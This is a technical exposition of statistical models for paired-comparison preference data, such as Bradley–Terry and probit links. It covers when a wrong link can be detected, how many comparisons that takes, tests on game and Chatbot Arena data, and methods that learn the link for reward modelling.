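Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under any symmetric, strictly increasing link, the two utility gaps are equal, and we can call each one unit. A is then two units better than C, so the share of judges who prefer A to C is the link's value at 2. If C beats a fourth answer, D, 75% of the time, the share who prefer A to D is the value at 3. An answer that beats C exactly as often as it loses to B lies halfway between them, so the share who prefer it to C is the value at one half.

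With enough answers, this procedure traces the curve, up to the choice of unit, but only as far as the largest utility difference in the data.

Kallus proves a general version. Suppose that two different sets of rewards, each with its own link, imply the same choice probabilities for every pair of answers. The reward differences in one set must then be a non-decreasing function m of those in the other. If three answers are u and v apart, their differences have to add up in both sets, so

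m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is the functional equation that earlier ruled out an exact logistic fit under any other link. If it holds over a rich enough range of differences, m must be a straight line. The two sets of rewards can then differ only by a common multiplier and, for each prompt, a constant added to the rewards of all its answers. Neither difference changes which policy is best at a fixed divergence from the starting policy.

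In Kallus's Theorem 3, "rich enough" means that for every possible difference u and every sufficiently small v, some prompt has three answers that are u and v apart, and all three pairs have a chance of appearing in the data. Kallus assumes that each prompt has finitely many possible answers, so these differences have to come from many prompts, and the same link has to apply to all of them.

Three answers alone can rule out a logistic link but cannot identify its replacement. If P_AC is larger than both P_AB and P_BC, where A is the best answer, B the middle one and C the worst, some symmetric, increasing link fits all three probabilities exactly.

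Isolated pairs reveal even less about the link. If each prompt has only two answers and each answer has its own freely fitted score, any link that can produce the observed choice percentages fits them perfectly, however much data there is.

A reward model that computes scores from shared features connects the prompts, but any test of the link then depends on how the features enter the reward. In an earlier example, pairs of answers differed by either 1 or 3 units of one feature, and probit judges produced log-odds of 1.67 and 6.61. The second number is almost four times the first, so the link cannot be logistic if utility is proportional to the feature. But a logistic link would fit equally well if a 3-unit gap added almost four times as much utility as a 1-unit gap.

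### How many comparisons it takes

Even when the data could in principle expose a wrong link, the sample may be too small. Take the earlier probit judges and three answers with utilities 2, 1 and 0. Write L for the log-odds of a pair and consider

d = L_AC − L_AB − L_BC.

Under any Bradley–Terry model, d is zero. For these judges it is 3.760 − 1.668 − 1.668 = 0.424.

With n comparisons of a pair, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/[nP(1 − P)]. Adding the variances for the three pairs gives

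variance of d ≈ (7.5 + 7.5 + 45.0)/n = 60/n.

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the departure if d is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting 0.424 equal to 2.80√(60/n) gives

n = 60 × (2.80/0.424)² ≈ 2,600

comparisons of each pair, or about 7,900 in total.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the lopsided pair, A and C, because upsets are rare. In 2,600 comparisons of the two, the probit judges would choose C about 59 times, while the best logistic fit would predict about 80, so the test depends largely on a difference of about 20 votes.

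The table repeats the calculation for other evenly spaced answers. The Cauchy judges in the last row choose between neighbouring answers with the same probability as the probit judges in the second row.

| Link | Neighbouring answers | Best against worst | Comparisons of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, utilities 0.5 apart | 69.1% | 84.1% | 45,000 |
| Probit, utilities 1 apart | 84.1% | 97.7% | 2,600 |
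| Probit, utilities 1.2 apart | 88.5% | 99.2% | 2,200 |
| Cauchy | 84.1% | 91.5% | 240 |

When choices follow a probit link and the answers have similar rewards, the choice probabilities lie on the part of the probit curve that looks most like a logistic one. Larger reward gaps make the two links easier to tell apart up to a point, but beyond it people choose the lower-reward answer so rarely that the required sample grows again. A heavy-tailed link is much easier to detect because it makes those choices common.

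Careless choices can make a probit link look logistic. If 4% of the judges' choices were coin flips, the probabilities in the second row would fall to 82.8% and 95.8%. A Bradley–Terry model fits these almost exactly, and detecting the discrepancy would take millions of comparisons. A fourth answer with a utility of −1 would make the discrepancy easier to detect, because the judges would choose A over it 97.9% of the time, while a logistic curve through the other probabilities would predict 99.1%. A good fit over a narrow range of utility differences is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the curve.

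Preference datasets rarely have anywhere near 2,600 judgements of one pair. Data for training reward models often contain a single choice for each pair of answers. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes, but these cover 129 language models, which form 8,256 pairs, so even there the average pair has only about 181 votes.

An analyst can try to make up for this by pooling many prompts. Suppose each prompt has three answers and judges compare each pair once. If nothing else connects the prompts, the analyst can learn only how often the three choices form a cycle. Under any symmetric, increasing link, this happens at most a quarter of the time. Logistic judges can produce any rate up to a quarter if the utilities are suitably spaced, so even data from millions of such prompts could not contradict a logistic link.

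Repeating each comparison allows a test of Bradley–Terry, because the model then makes a prediction that does not depend on the utilities. Suppose judges compare each pair of three answers twice, and the answers win three, two and one of their comparisons. Either the top answer beat the bottom one twice and the other two pairs were split, or the top answer beat the middle one twice, the middle one beat the bottom one twice, and the top and bottom answers split. Under Bradley–Terry, all sequences of choices with the same win totals are equally likely. The top answer beats the bottom one twice in four of the six possible sequences, so Bradley–Terry predicts this result in two thirds of such cases.

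With probit judges and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 on every prompt, the share is 71%. Only 12% of prompts would produce these win totals, so detecting the difference this way would take about 8,500 prompts and 51,000 choices.

### Why the probit and logistic links seemed interchangeable

Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination between Alternative Binary Response Models*, studied experiments with two possible outcomes, such as whether a dose of a drug has an effect. They found that telling a logistic curve from a normal one takes very large samples.

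The statistician Hal Stern later connected the two models through a family of links. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, describes this family as a race in which two players score points at random, at rates that depend on their strengths, and the first to reach s points wins. The log of the ratio of the two rates serves as the utility difference.

If s is 1, the stronger player's chance is a logistic function of that difference, which gives Bradley–Terry. If s is 2, the match is a best-of-three. A player who wins each point with probability p then wins the match with probability

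p²(3 − 2p).

As s grows, the better player becomes almost certain to win. If the analyst also rescales the utilities to keep the amount of noise fixed, the curve approaches the probit link, so Thurstone's model is the limiting case of the family. For this purpose, s does not have to be a whole number.

Neighbouring members of this family are very hard to tell apart. If three players are evenly spaced in strength and each beats the next weaker one 84.1% of the time, the best beats the worst 96.6% of the time when s is 1, 97.1% when s is 2 and 97.7% in the probit limit. By the calculation above, telling s = 2 from s = 1 would take about 13,600 matches between each pair.

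Stern proposed the family in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990). In *Are All Linear Paired Comparison Models Empirically Equivalent?* (1992), he concluded that such models are nearly equivalent for most practical purposes. ("Linear" here means that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores.)

This view made sense for the data that psychologists and statisticians usually had. Thurstone's school study had 250 judgements of each pair, and the Vienna study of universities had about 300. With 250, the test above would detect the probit link in a single triple only about 14% of the time. A study with many items has more triples and therefore more power, but the classic studies were small compared with the datasets from online games and chatbot rankings.

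"Nearly equivalent" also refers to how well the models fit the observed choices. As the earlier examples showed, two models can nearly match on every observed probability and still differ by almost 30% in the ratio they give for two reward differences.

### Tests on games and chatbot votes

Tang and colleagues had much more data. They tested Bradley–Terry on online chess, Go, Scrabble and StarCraft, professional tennis, the board game renju, types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena. They reported that it failed on all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Chatbot Arena and less than 0.0001 for the others.

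Their main test begins by swapping the two players at random in each game, which removes any advantage from moving first. It then splits the games into two random halves and uses one half to estimate a score s for each player. On the other half, it fits Bradley–Terry twice, once in its usual form and once with two extra terms added to the log-odds:

α₁s_i + α₂s_j.

If Bradley–Terry is correct, scores from separate games should improve the fit only by chance. Tang and colleagues use twice the gain in log-likelihood as the test statistic and compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which they widen by a quarter to allow for the large number of players.

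However, this test has a weakness that becomes clear if we rewrite the extra terms as

a(s_i − s_j) + b(s_i + s_j),

where a is half of α₁ − α₂ and b is half of α₁ + α₂. The part with a adds nothing, because the model already gives every player a free score and can absorb it. The part with b favours whichever player comes first in the data, by an amount that depends on how strong the two players are. Since the order is random, no such advantage exists on average, whatever the true link.

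The extra terms therefore cannot detect a wrong symmetric link, cycles or changes in strength, so the rejections in chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft, tennis and renju are hard to interpret. One possibility is that the numerical fit, with thousands of free scores, stopped slightly short of the optimum, so the scores from the other half still helped.

On Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone, the score terms did not reject Bradley–Terry. Tang and colleagues then tried a different pair of terms, in which each item has two learned numbers, u and v, and the log-odds can include

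u_iv_j − u_jv_i.

This expression can represent both cycles and a wrong link. If u is the sine of an item's utility and v is the cosine, the expression equals the sine of the utility difference, which compresses large differences as a heavy-tailed link does. Exponential functions can instead stretch large differences.

The result for Chatbot Arena came from these terms. It was a second attempt, but it is still good evidence that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the votes exactly. It does not show whether the misfit comes from the link, cycles, or some other way a model's advantage depends on its opponent. For instance, visitors might ask different pairs of models different kinds of questions.

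The departure also seems small. On Chatbot Arena, Tang and colleagues found that the best fit with several numbers per model was barely better than the best Bradley–Terry fit, although each model appeared in more than 23,000 votes on average.

Another test by Tang and colleagues can detect changes in players' strength. It replaces the scores from the other half of the data with each player's Elo rating just before the game. They designed it because matchmaking systems choose opponents based on past results, which could undermine the random split.

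With ratings that adapt slowly, the test did not reject Bradley–Terry for renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). With ratings that adapt eight times as fast, it rejected the model overwhelmingly for both. Fast-adapting ratings reflect a player's recent form, so this pattern suggests that players' strengths change over time. A logistic link with changing utilities could explain the pattern. For Chatbot Arena, the test rejected Bradley–Terry at both speeds, which could reflect changes in the voters, their prompts or the models served under the same names.

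Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for any chosen link. It uses half of each pair's comparisons to fit the scores and the other half to check the fitted probabilities. Suppose that the fitted probability for a pair is F, and that the first item wins Z of the k comparisons in the second half. The pair then contributes

Z(Z − 1)/[k(k − 1)] − 2F(Z/k) + F².

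The first term is the share of all pairs of comparisons in which the item won both, and its average is P², where P is the true probability. The expression therefore averages P² − 2FP + F², which is (P − F)². Summing the expression over all pairs of items gives an estimate of the total squared error in the fitted probabilities.

Squaring the difference between Z/k and F would not work, because random variation in the votes would make even a correct model look wrong. For an evenly matched pair with 90 comparisons, this variation adds an average of 0.0028 to the squared difference, about 45 times the square of the 0.8-percentage-point error in the probit example.

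Makur and Singh set the cutoff for the total by simulating data from the chosen link with many random sets of scores and taking the 95th percentile of the results. They also prove that if judges compare every pair k times, the smallest average error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items. More items can therefore make up for fewer comparisons of each pair. Their theory covers the probit and logistic links, but covers the Cauchy link only for close pairs.

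They applied the test to many random splits of Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the five models that appeared most often and working up to 21. With few models, the statistic exceeded the threshold in only about 10% of the splits, for both the logistic and probit links. With 21 models, it did so in about 60%. They suggest that groups of about nine models are small enough for accurate modelling.

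Every split uses the same votes, so these percentages are not independent. The better results for small groups may also be partly due to the test's lower power there.

The logistic and probit links get similar results on the test, and both fit poorly with 21 models, so replacing one with the other would not solve the problem. Makur and Singh also kept the order of the answers, counting votes with model i first separately from votes with model j first. Both links assume that order makes no difference. Even the best symmetric link would fail this test if voters favoured one position strongly enough.

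### Predicting well with the wrong model

A statistical test with enough data will reject any model that is not exactly right, so a rejection does not mean the model predicts badly. Tang and colleagues compared several rating systems by how well they predicted each game from the games before it.

Elo gives each player one score and uses a logistic link. Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain each score is, Glicko with a logistic link and TrueSkill with a probit one. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The simplest alternative keeps a separate win record for each pair. The table gives the average logarithmic loss for five of the eight datasets. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.6931.

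| Data | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pair records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

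Pair records require no assumption about a link or a common order, but they did little better than a coin flip in tennis because the 7,245 players form about 26 million pairs and the dataset has only 190,230 matches. Elo estimates only one number per player. In Hearthstone, with only 27 deck types, the more flexible methods had enough data to do better.

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a method's total loss into two parts. The first is the loss its best fixed set of scores would have had, which reflects how wrong the model is. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the scores as games are played. With suitable settings, Elo's average regret is at most proportional to √(N/T) for N players and T games. This bound holds even if the link is wrong and players' strengths change.

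A more flexible method can reduce the first part but usually has more regret. The regret matters more when each player has few games. A developer deciding whether to estimate the link from a small preference dataset faces the same trade-off.

The comparison between Glicko and TrueSkill comes closest to comparing the links directly. TrueSkill predicted better in five of the eight datasets and Glicko in the other three. Their update rules also differ, so this result is only weak evidence about the link, but it fits the older view that choosing probit or logistic makes little difference to predictions.

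### Learning the link along with the scores

Instead of testing a particular link, an analyst can estimate it. Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley–Terry model assumes only that the link is symmetric and never decreases. It begins with an ordinary logistic fit and then alternates between two steps:

- Keeping the scores fixed, it sorts the pairs by score difference and finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches their win rates. Wherever a larger difference has a lower win rate than a smaller one, the method averages the two.
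- Keeping the curve fixed, it adjusts the scores to fit the win rates better.

Neither step makes the fit to the training data worse. But with the learned curve, the second step is no longer a convex problem, so the method might not find the best scores. Too many rounds also lead to overfitting. Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation, setting aside parts of the data in turn and checking how well the model predicts them.

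To see when this helps, Yamasaki simulated players with normally distributed strengths and match outcomes that followed a Cauchy link. There were 25 to 400 players, and each pair played 1, 5 or 25 matches. The models learned from 10% to 90% of the pairs and predicted the rest. Yamasaki repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

Learning the link improved predictions in many of these settings, most clearly when there was either a lot of data or very little. With many players or many matches, there was enough data to correct the wrong link. With very little data, the ordinary logistic fit produced extreme scores, and the learned curve limited their effect on the predictions. Yamasaki attributes this second improvement to overfitting by the logistic model rather than to a wrong link. In most cases, predictions were best after updating the curve once, without adjusting the scores again.

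The method also usually improved the ranking, partly because it allows ties. The learned curve may be flat around zero, so two players with slightly different scores can each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. Yamasaki considers this a sensible way to withhold judgement when the data are insufficient. Because small differences in score may mean nothing, Yamasaki ranks players by their total predicted wins.

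The tests on real data used one season from each of three sports. The Premier League had 20 teams and 380 matches, and Major League Baseball had 30 teams and 2,430 games. The men's professional tennis tour had 457 players and 2,944 matches, and only 2.4% of all possible pairs of players met.

Learning the link improved predictions for football and baseball when the model was trained on only a small share of the pairs. For tennis, it helped over a wider range of training shares. Yamasaki suggests that the tennis result might come from correcting a wrong link, but notes that this is hard to verify with real matches. In the simulations, a learned curve could improve predictions just by reducing overfitting, so better predictions alone do not show that the true link isn't logistic.

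Kallus uses similar ideas to train a language model without assuming a particular link. One of the methods alternates between fitting a non-decreasing curve to the choices and adjusting the model. Kallus proves that this method's policy approaches the best one as the data grow, but does not prove how quickly. The flat stretches of the curve provided little training signal, so Kallus smoothed the curve and mixed in 5% of a logistic one.

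Another method estimates the choice probability at each reward difference by averaging the choices on similar pairs. For simple classes of policy, Kallus proves that the error in the learned rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of comparisons. This is close to the usual rate when the link is known, so in large samples, not knowing the link need not slow learning much.

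The guarantee assumes that the underlying curves are smooth and that the policy class contains the best policy. It also requires the comparisons to distinguish a change in the link from a change in the rewards. A dataset of isolated pairs whose scores are unconstrained does not meet this last requirement.
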